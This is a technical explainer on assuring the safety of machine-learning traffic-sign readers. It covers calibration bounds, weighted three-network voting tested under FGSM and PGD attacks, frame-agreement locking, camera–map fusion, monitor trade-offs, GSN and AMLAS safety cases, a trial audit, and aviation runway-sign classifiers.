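The extended wrapper gave its lowest bound, 0.72%, in 65.9% of cases. The single-image wrapper's lowest bound was more than twice as high and applied to about half as many cases. A car could, for example, accept a new speed limit only when the bound is below 1% and otherwise wait for another frame.

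The 99.9% confidence is probably too high, because the bound treats all the calibration images as separate samples. The images show 392 physical signs, each with 28 sets of artificial weather and other defects, and ten successive images from each series. If only the number of physical signs counted, a perfect result on all 392 would still give a bound of 1.7%. The different weather settings add some information, so the correct bound lies somewhere between 1.7% and the one calculated from all the images. Both are far from a limit such as 1 in 10,000.

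### Three networks with weighted votes

An N-version system runs several networks on the same image and combines their answers. Gao and colleagues trained three classifiers of different designs (AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0) separately on GTSRB. They used half the test images to set the voting weights and the other half to evaluate the system.

The system multiplies each network's softmax outputs by that network's weight, adds the results for each class and picks the class with the highest total. The weight is inversely proportional to the network's risk score, which counts more harmful errors more heavily. The weights are 0.126 for AlexNet, 0.301 for VGG16 and 0.573 for EfficientNetB0. A network that confuses signs in dangerous ways therefore has less influence on the classification of every sign, including signs it reads well.

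Suppose the three networks assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 to class 80, and the rest to class 30. A majority vote would choose 80. The weighted total for 80 is 0.126 × 0.9 + 0.301 × 0.6 + 0.573 × 0.2 = 0.41, which leaves 0.59 for 30, so the system reports 30. If the weights were applied to each network's top class instead of its probabilities, EfficientNetB0 would always decide the result, because its weight of 0.573 is more than half the total.

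On the first split of the test images, the weighted system made 11 severe errors, compared with 17 for EfficientNetB0. Gao and colleagues then drew a new random split and attacked the networks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel once, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this in ten smaller steps. Both attacks could change each pixel value by at most 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table shows accuracy and the number of severe errors.

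| System | Original images | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28%, 33 severe | 92.95%, 52 severe | 46.90%, 539 severe |
| VGG16 | 97.34%, 20 severe | 96.50%, 29 severe | 56.77%, 195 severe |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16%, 16 severe | 97.32%, 22 severe | 55.47%, 118 severe |
| Weighted system | 98.35%, 14 severe | 98.15%, 15 severe | 62.20%, 48 severe |

On original images, the advantage over the best single network shrank from six severe errors to two, so it may be mostly chance. The advantage under PGD is much larger, but the system still misread more than a third of the signs. On ArTS, a collection of Arabic traffic signs, the system was 99.65% accurate and made no severe errors, but two of the single networks also made none. Under PGD, it was 93.07% accurate with 15 severe errors, while EfficientNetB0 was 92.14% accurate with 40.

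The networks share many of their mistakes. On the first split, their error rates were 5.8%, 2.6% and 1.9%. If their errors were independent, two or more networks would be wrong on about 0.3% of images. A simple majority vote was wrong on 2.1%, about seven times as many, and did slightly worse than EfficientNetB0 alone.

When all three networks disagreed, the majority-vote system used AlexNet's answer, although AlexNet was the least accurate. A monitor should instead reject the reading in that case, because the disagreement is evidence that something is wrong.

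### Agreement over frames

Requiring several detections before the car acts also filters out brief errors. Edge-TSR locks a sign's class once at least three of its last five readings agree and their average confidence is high enough. It changes a locked class only if three of the five agree on another class with clearly higher confidence.

On video of busy city streets at night, this raised accuracy from 64.75% to 75.33%, counting missed signs as errors. Voting without locking raised it only to 65.17%. Locking based on confidence alone lowered it to 62.64%, because the system often locked onto a brief misreading. Mishra and colleagues also added their tracking, voting and filtering to a different sign reader. Its average precision per class rose from 59% to 67%, but its accuracy fell from 73% to 67%, partly because the tracker dropped some weaker detections.

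In a test drive, Edge-TSR took about five readings a second, so at 71 km/h the car travelled four metres between readings. The system had enough time to lock a class for signs in view for two or three seconds, but it could miss signs that appeared only briefly at junctions and motorway exits.

Agreement between frames doesn't show that a reading is correct, because a system can misread a 30 sign as 80 in every frame. The sign memory that *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) found in commercial systems can then prolong the mistake.

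### The map and the list of valid limits

By this stage the system has a single speed limit, which it can compare with the one in the navigation map. *Connectivity based fusion speed limit assist* (2025), a US patent, describes a control unit that does this. Fog and blur don't affect the map. TomTom's *Whitepaper ADAS Map Speed Limits* reports that in Euro NCAP's 2019 tests, camera-based systems averaged 2.4 points out of 3, while a system that combined camera and map got the full 3. TomTom has a commercial interest in this result because it sells maps, and the cars tested are now old.

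Maps have their own errors. Kia says that wrong navigation or GPS data, new roads, roadworks and an unstable connection to the map server can affect its system. In *connected speed limit information*, which advertises a service for updating limits, Bosch says that conventional maps are frequently outdated and cause wrong displays and unnecessary braking.

Suppose the camera system misreads 1% of signs and the map is wrong for 5% of them, independently. The camera and map then disagree at about 5.9% of signs, and the map is wrong in about five out of six of these cases. A car that always used the map would replace far more correct camera readings than incorrect ones. A recital in the European Union's speed-assistance regulation also states that actual signs with numbers should always take precedence over other information in the car.

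A disagreement between the camera and the map is still a good reason to check the reading again. A camera reading of 80 where the map has 30 needs more evidence than the reverse. It would also help to know how reliable each map entry is, and *Guideline ISA Intelligent Speed Assistance*, from the traveller information industry group TISA, has a section on labelling confidence levels.

The last guard compares the reading with a list of limits that exist in the country. The list is easy to compile because the European regulation, as published on Lexaris, provides for a catalogue of the road signs used in each member state. This check would have blocked the 100 mph readings in the British road test. But it can't catch any of the 56 possible confusions among GTSRB's speed limits, because all eight limits exist in Germany. The check also depends on identifying the country the car is in, which should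 be done by GPS rather than a setting the driver may forget to change at the border.

### What a monitor lets through

Take a classifier that misreads 1% of signs and a monitor that catches 90% of the errors but also rejects 2% of the good readings. Out of 10,000 readings:

| | Wrong readings | Good readings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the monitor | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Rejected | 90 | 198 | 288 |
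| Accepted | 10 | 9,702 | 9,712 |

Undetected errors fall from 1% to 0.1%, and the car loses 2.9% of its readings. More than two thirds of the rejected readings were correct, because correct readings far outnumber incorrect ones.

Engineers could reduce undetected errors to 1 in 10,000 by adding a second monitor with the same performance, provided it misses errors independently of the first. Rejections would then rise to about 4.9%. If both monitors miss the same ten errors, the second catches nothing new and may still reject more good readings. Seven guards that each reject a different 2% of good readings would together reject 14% of them, so a guard is worth adding only if it catches errors that the others miss.

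The 0.1% also depends on the conditions. If the classifier misreads 20% of signs in fog and the monitor still catches 90% of those errors, errors on 2% of signs get through. The car then needs a separate rule for fog, such as a lower speed.

Testing a monitor requires many classifier errors. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 10% of errors, testers need it to catch 29 out of 29. A classifier that is wrong 1% of the time makes 29 errors in about 2,900 signs. A monitor that misses one error in ten will almost certainly fail this test, so confirming a catch rate close to 90% takes far more signs. Developers can create errors faster with artificial fog or unfamiliar signs, but the result may not apply to errors on the road.

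### What a rejection costs

In a driver aid, rejecting a reading does little harm if the display goes blank, because the driver can still read the sign. If the display keeps the old limit instead, it will be wrong whenever the monitor rejects a reading of a sign that changes the limit. The monitor in the example would also lower the share of signs for which the car shows the right limit from 99% to 97%. Thatcham counted both missed and misread limits as failures, so a manufacturer seeking a good score in such a test has a reason to display uncertain readings rather than reject them.

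A driverless car has nobody to read a sign that the monitor rejects, so it needs a safe response to every rejection. At the 240 signs an hour that Stallkamp and colleagues recorded, the monitor would reject about seven signs an hour, roughly five of which the classifier had read correctly. It would let through about one error every four hours, though many of these errors would be harmless.

The car can often resolve a rejection by waiting, since the sign grows larger as it approaches. But slowing from 80 to 30 km/h at a comfortable 3 metres per second squared takes about 70 metres. If the car still can't tell at that distance which limit applies, it has to start braking as if the limit were 30, and speed up again if later frames show 80. Most false alarms then cause only a brief slowdown, which somewhat raises the risk that another vehicle hits the car from behind.

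## Assembling the safety case and keeping it valid

By the time a sign reader is ready for the road, its developer has a hazard analysis, several datasets, test results, perhaps some proofs, and a set of run-time monitors. An assessor who receives these as separate reports can't tell which result supports which conclusion. The safety case has to show this, and safety engineers often draw it as a diagram.

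### Goal structuring notation

The usual language for these diagrams is goal structuring notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements.

| Element | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A claim | The detector finds stop signs in at least 95% of frames |
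| Strategy | How smaller claims support a larger one | Argue separately for each kind of weather |
| Solution | A reference to evidence | The report of the fog test |
| Context | Information that limits the claim | British roads |
| Assumption | A statement accepted without support | The brakes perform as specified |
| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why 95% is strict enough |

One kind of arrow means "supported by" and leads from a goal down to smaller goals and finally to evidence. The other means "in the context of". A small diamond under a goal shows that nobody has supported that goal yet. No goal may support itself, even through a chain of other goals.

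Contexts and assumptions apply to the whole branch below the point where the author attaches them. If an assumption turns out to be false, every claim in its branch is in doubt.

The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses that drawing an argument in GSN doesn't make it true. It recommends that reviewers argue against the claims to counter the authors' bias.

### The stop-sign argument in five fragments

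Hawkins's British example includes five fragments of a GSN argument that together form the case for the stop-sign detector. They follow AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that Hawkins and colleagues at York published in 2021. Its six stages are scope, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. For each stage, AMLAS lists the evidence to produce and provides an argument template to fill in with the project's details. A complete case has 34 pieces of evidence, according to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, which applied the method to a braking system that detects pedestrians.

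*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out the arguments in full, using the same stop-sign example. For each claim, the last column of the table adds a doubt that would defeat it.

| Fragment | Main claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The detector meets the safety requirements assigned to it, in the stated environment | The other fragments | The requirements permit the car to miss one stop sign in twenty |
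| 2. Requirements | A mean average precision of 0.90 captures those requirements, and the network achieves it | Expert review or simulation, plus fragment 5 | A detector can score 0.90 and never find a tenth of the signs |
| 3. Data | The data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | A report justifying the data requirements, and checks against each one | German data lacks some British signs |
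| 4. Learning | The type of network, its settings and the training process are suitable | Development log and internal test results | Pictures of one physical sign are in both training and test data |
| 5. Verification | The network meets each requirement on data its developers did not use | Independent tests and formal proofs | Real fog affects the network more than artificial haze |

Fragment 1 assumes that the safety analysis of the vehicle identified the right requirements. AMLAS leaves that to the safety case for the whole car. This division of work is sensible, but an assessor who reads only the detector's argument could find every claim supported and still approve a car that drives past stop signs. Paterson and colleagues do correct one requirement by limiting false detections to a probability below 1% per frame, which removes the ambiguity in the British wording.

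For fragment 2, AMLAS suggests simulating a car whose detector meets the requirement and observing how it drives. This could expose the weakness of the 0.90 requirement, because developers can simulate a detector that reaches that score but misses the same signs in every frame. If the simulated car then runs a stop sign, the requirement is wrong, even if the real network meets it.

Fragments 3 and 4 attach to fragment 2 at black squares called **assurance claim points**, which mark where the argument needs separate reasons for confidence. Good data and careful training are reasons to trust the network and the data behind the test results in fragment 5, but they don't show that the network finds stop signs.

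The development log in fragment 4 records choices that an assessor can challenge. Hawkins starts from a network built for an autonomous truck, arguing that the road scenes are similar enough. A truck's camera often sits higher than a car's, so an assessor could ask for evidence of that similarity. Hawkins then trains many candidates and picks a Pareto-optimal one, meaning that no other candidate does better on missed signs without doing worse on false ones. Usually several candidates qualify, so the log also has to explain how much a false stop matters compared with a missed sign.

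Besides good test results, Fragment 5 requires developers to show that the test images are hard enough to check what the requirement was meant to achieve, and that the test computer behaves like the one in the car. Similarly, if they use a formal proof, they must show that the mathematical model matches the network and its surroundings. For the haze result, they must also show that fog on the car's roads stays below the tested level. The example has no evidence for this, and Paterson and colleagues describe their own version of the haze curve as illustrative.

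The British example has no fragment for **deployment**, the sixth stage of AMLAS. Paterson and colleagues explain why this stage matters with an example in which developers train the network with one software library, but the car's computer needs a lighter library that stores the weights less precisely. The network in the car then differs slightly from the one tested in fragment 5, so the developers have to repeat the tests on the car's hardware.

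Researchers have applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to software that recommends treatment for sepsis, as well as to the pedestrian brake. These studies show that AMLAS is usable, but not that it makes systems safer. Paterson and colleagues list three open questions: how to define precise metrics, how to justify the data criteria, and how to check that requirements and evidence remain valid in use. The first two are also weak points of the stop-sign argument.

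### The same claim for two designs

Suppose the maker of a driverless taxi claims that, on German roads in daylight, its classifier reads a 30 sign as 80 on fewer than 1 in 10,000 signs. The table shows the supporting claims for an undivided classifier and for one made of concept modules.

| Subject | Undivided classifier | Concept modules |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 is strict enough | The same |
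| Task | Labelled pictures define each class well enough | Each module reports one feature that a person can describe |
| Data | The pictures represent every class in every condition | The pictures represent every feature, including where it appears without its usual companions |
| Test | No such error on 30,000 new 30 signs | The same, for the complete classifier |
| Hardware | The car's computer gives the same answers | The same |
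| Feature list | None | Signs that require different behaviour have different codes |
| Combining rule | None | Correct features always produce the correct sign |
| Interface | None | The "digit 3" output depends on the digit 3 and nothing else |
| Joint errors | None | One cause rarely misleads several modules at once |

The claim about the **task** becomes simpler, because reviewers can agree on what each module should report. The claim about **locating faults** also becomes easier to support, as long as the taxi records its interface values.

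The modular design adds four claims, and two of them are easy to check. For the feature list, a short program can compare the codes of all 903 pairs of GTSRB signs to confirm that no two signs share a code. The claim would fail for a sign outside the table, such as the German 10 km/h sign, which would have the same code as the 100 sign.

For the **combining rule**, the same program can try all 43 correct codes and the 1,892 codes with one wrong feature, and list every case where one error produces a different sign. No other evidence in the argument is more complete. This evidence is invalid if the table is wrong, so a second person should compare the table with the official sign regulations.

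The **interface** claim is much harder to support. Testers can draw artificial signs, edit digits out of photographs, or combine familiar features in new ways. When Ngo and colleagues tested new combinations, most answers were wrong even with separately trained networks, so a developer can't assume the claim holds.

The only direct evidence about joint errors comes from running all the modules on the same signs. A claim based on separate error rates would not hold if, for example, a blurred 3 looked like an 8 to several modules at once.

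If the complete classifier passes the test on 30,000 signs, that result supports the error rate of 1 in 10,000 without any claim about joint errors. The modular argument is longer and gives no better figure for the error rate. It can help investigators explain a failure and can reduce the work after a change, but both advantages depend on the interface claim. For example, if the "digit 3" module actually responds to the red border, investigators will look for the fault in the wrong place.

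A developer can include some of this evidence without splitting the network. The argument template by Schwalbe and Schels has a branch for showing that an undivided classifier uses the right concepts.

### A trial audit of a sign classifier

An assessor has to turn each claim into a check with a clear result. In 2023, Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues tried this on a traffic-sign classifier in *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*. They came from the car-parts supplier ZF, the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security.

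One paper presents 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, some adapted from existing safety and security standards. The researchers compared ten possible uses for a first trial and chose a system that only displays signs to the driver. They rated its relevance to safety as low, but it was simple to audit. The network was a ResNet-18 trained on GTSRB, and the paper reports the results for three requirements.

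| Requirement | How they checked it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Accuracy in simulated heavy rain, which had to exceed 90% | Failed, at about 79% |
| Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Review of documents, code and datasets | Passed |
| Someone can explain the network's decisions | Heat maps for 60 pictures from each class | Passed |

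The rain test covered 2,580 pictures, and the result was far enough below the 90% threshold that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the auditors chose that threshold as an example, and the same result would have passed at 75%. In a real audit, someone would have to derive the threshold from the hazards, and an expert would have to check that the artificial raindrops resemble real ones.

Alagarswamy and colleagues repeated the check with a deliberate attack on the pixels, and accuracy fell to about 21%. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, ten times the limit in the tests by Gao and colleagues, so the result is weak evidence about small disturbances. Alagarswamy and colleagues consider attacks on physical signs a greater threat.

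The two passes are weaker evidence than the failure. To check independence, the auditors confirmed that the three datasets shared no pictures. They warn against splitting pictures from one recording between datasets, but don't mention checking whether all 30 GTSRB pictures of a physical sign were in the same dataset.

For **explained decisions**, the auditors used Grad-CAM, which colours the parts of a picture that most influenced the answer. These were in the centre of the pictures, so the auditors concluded that the network was using the sign. However, GTSRB pictures are close crops with the sign in the middle, so a network could produce the same heat map while misreading 30 as 80 or recognising a sign from the wrong part of its symbol. A stricter check would be to remove the 3 from a 30 sign and see whether the answer changes.

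The audit shows that general requirements can become working tests, and that a network can fail one of them. It covered only the classifier, without a detector, a camera or a car's computer. Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to test the remaining requirements and more realistic systems.

### Two networks for runway signs

Aviation has stricter rules for software, and some cannot be applied to a neural network. A research group at the Technical University of Munich, with a co-author at NASA's Ames Research Center, looked for a way around this, using the example of a system that reads the signs beside runways and taxiways.

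Aircraft software has a design assurance level (DAL) from A, the strictest, to E. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel's *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* assigns the same network different levels depending on its use. Level D is enough if the network only reads signs out to the pilot, but it needs level C if it can warn the pilot and brake the aircraft, and level B or A if it steers an aircraft without a pilot.

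They first argued for level D, where the rules mainly require tests against the requirements. They used 500 pictures from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones from videos, and reported more than 99% correct detections on both kinds of test picture combined. The real pictures alone could not have confirmed the required 95%, because even a perfect result on 50 independent pictures rules out only error rates above about 6%. The team chose the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily and did no formal safety assessment.

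Level C requires developers to trace each part of the software design to a requirement and to show that the tests cover the design and the code. Nobody can trace a network's individual weights to a requirement. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues therefore added a second network and a monitor that blocks the output when the two networks disagree. They argue that each network then needs to meet only level D, although the whole system must meet level C.

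The two networks were made as different as possible. One is a YOLOv2 detector written in MATLAB, and the other is a Faster R-CNN detector written in Python. Different people built them and trained them on pictures from two different flight simulators.

The team then went through 23 objectives that aviation standards add at level C. They report that they met 14 directly, covered 4 by testing the networks on an ordinary computer instead of the aircraft's, and justified 5 through the architecture. Their table, however, uses the architecture to justify only 4 of those 5. The fifth concerns how parts of the software exchange data and control each other. Conventional methods could meet it, but the team left that work out of the study.

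A neural network can't meet four of the objectives in the usual way. Those four rely on the architecture instead, so the argument depends on whether the two networks make different mistakes. The team gives reasons to expect this but doesn't report how often both networks made the same mistake. If both give the same wrong reading of a dirty sign, the monitor detects no disagreement and lets the error through. Two simulators may also leave out the same things, such as the glare on a wet sign.

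The monitor's threshold raises another doubt. The monitor accepts two boxes if their overlap (intersection over union) is at least 0.32, so two boxes of equal size can be half a width apart and still count as agreeing. The team chose this value to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, but gives no calculation of how many dangerous errors it lets through. They also report a mean overlap of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. Values between 0 and 1 with that mean can't have a standard deviation above 0.47, so this must be a mistake, and an assessor would ask for the data.

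The study provides a worked argument for level C, but it didn't cover the camera or the aircraft's computer, and no aviation authority approved the system. Its approach could suit a traffic-sign reader with two complete classifiers, but it doesn't carry over to concept modules because most of them are not redundant.

### Which evidence a change cancels

A safety case describes one version of a system in one setting. When something changes, engineers can find the contexts and assumptions that no longer hold and re-examine every claim below them. The table applies this to four changes.

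| Change | Undivided classifier | Concept modules |
|---|---|---|
| New sign design | New pictures, retraining, and new tests for every class | A new code, a new module if the sign has a new feature, and tests of the old modules and the complete classifier on the new sign |
| New camera | All test results and proofs, and the claim that the data is relevant | The same, for every module. The table of codes stays valid |
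| New country | Requirements, data, retraining, and new tests for every class | Requirements, the table of codes, tests of each module on local designs, and tests of the complete classifier |
| One retrained module | There are no modules, so any retraining cancels the test results for every class | Tests of that module and of the complete classifier |

Modules help most when a new sign design is introduced. If the sign uses only familiar features, engineers can add one row to the table without retraining any network. They still have to test the sign, because modules often fail on new combinations of features. They must also check that the new sign's code isn't too close to an existing one.

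A new camera affects every module, since they all receive its pictures. Developers may be able to show that the old evidence still applies, as Hawkins does by arguing that the car's camera performs comparably to the one that recorded the data. Running both cameras on the same drive and comparing the readings would be stronger evidence. If the pictures differ noticeably, splitting the classifier saves almost no testing.

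In a new country, familiar features may look different. Digits may be in another typeface, and warning signs may be yellow diamonds. A 50 may also mean miles per hour, which no test of the classifier would reveal, so the requirements and the software that sets the speed have to account for it. A larger set of signs also makes it more likely that two of them share a code.

After retraining one module, developers can keep the other modules' own test results. But the complete classifier has changed, so they need new evidence of its error rate, and supporting a limit of 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 new signs. With either design, a company that releases four updates a year would need 120,000 new signs a year for this one confusion. The old test pictures can still reveal errors that an update has introduced.

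A software update can have the same effect without any retraining. Paterson and colleagues apply their deployment checks to the component's first release and to every later update. If a new version of a library rounds numbers differently, developers have to show that the classifier's answers still meet the requirements.

### When field data contradicts the argument

ISO/PAS 8800 requires manufacturers to re-evaluate the safety argument while their cars are in use. Paterson and colleagues distinguish two kinds of monitoring for this. Online monitoring checks the component's performance against its requirements during operation. Offline monitoring looks for wider changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable.

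Their example of the second kind comes from a system that helps doctors diagnose prostate cancer. In use, a hazard emerged in which the system correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue. The original hazard analysis hadn't included this, so the team had to go back to the first stage of AMLAS. A sign reader could have a similar problem if a road authority introduced signs whose limit applies only to some vehicles. The taxi could then drive at the wrong speed even if the classifier read every number correctly.

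The maker can decide in advance how many errors would overturn the claim about 30 and 80. At the limit of 1 in 10,000, a fleet that passes 100,000 signs for 30 would misread about ten of them as 80 on average. If errors are independent, the chance of 16 or more is just under 5%, so it would be reasonable to withdraw the claim at 16.

This works only if the fleet detects its errors, and a driverless taxi has nobody on board to report them. It has to rely on signals such as a mismatch with the map or a different reading closer to the sign. If these signals reveal only half the errors, the maker should expect to count five at the limit and should withdraw the claim if the count reaches ten. To estimate the share of errors the signals reveal, staff would have to review a random sample of recordings, including those in which nothing seemed wrong.

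The errors may also be far from independent. Taxis that work in one district pass the same signs every day, and a single overgrown sign could cause all 16 errors. Those errors would then be weak evidence about the error rate on other signs, but they would strongly suggest a triggering condition that the hazard analysis may have missed. The maker should therefore count physical signs as well as readings.

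Suppose the errors come from many signs, all in wet snow. With an undivided classifier, the errors refute the claim that the data was complete, and the maker has to collect snowy pictures, retrain the network and repeat the tests for every class. With concept modules, the recorded values might show that when a sign reading 30 is snowy, the module for the digit 3 misses the 3 and the module for the digit 8 detects an 8 that isn't there. The maker could then retrain only those two modules, but would still have to test the complete classifier again.

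A faster response is to narrow the claim. Hawkins mentions renegotiating the requirements so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. The taxi company could keep its cars off the road in wet snow until it has the new evidence, provided the cars can detect wet snow reliably.
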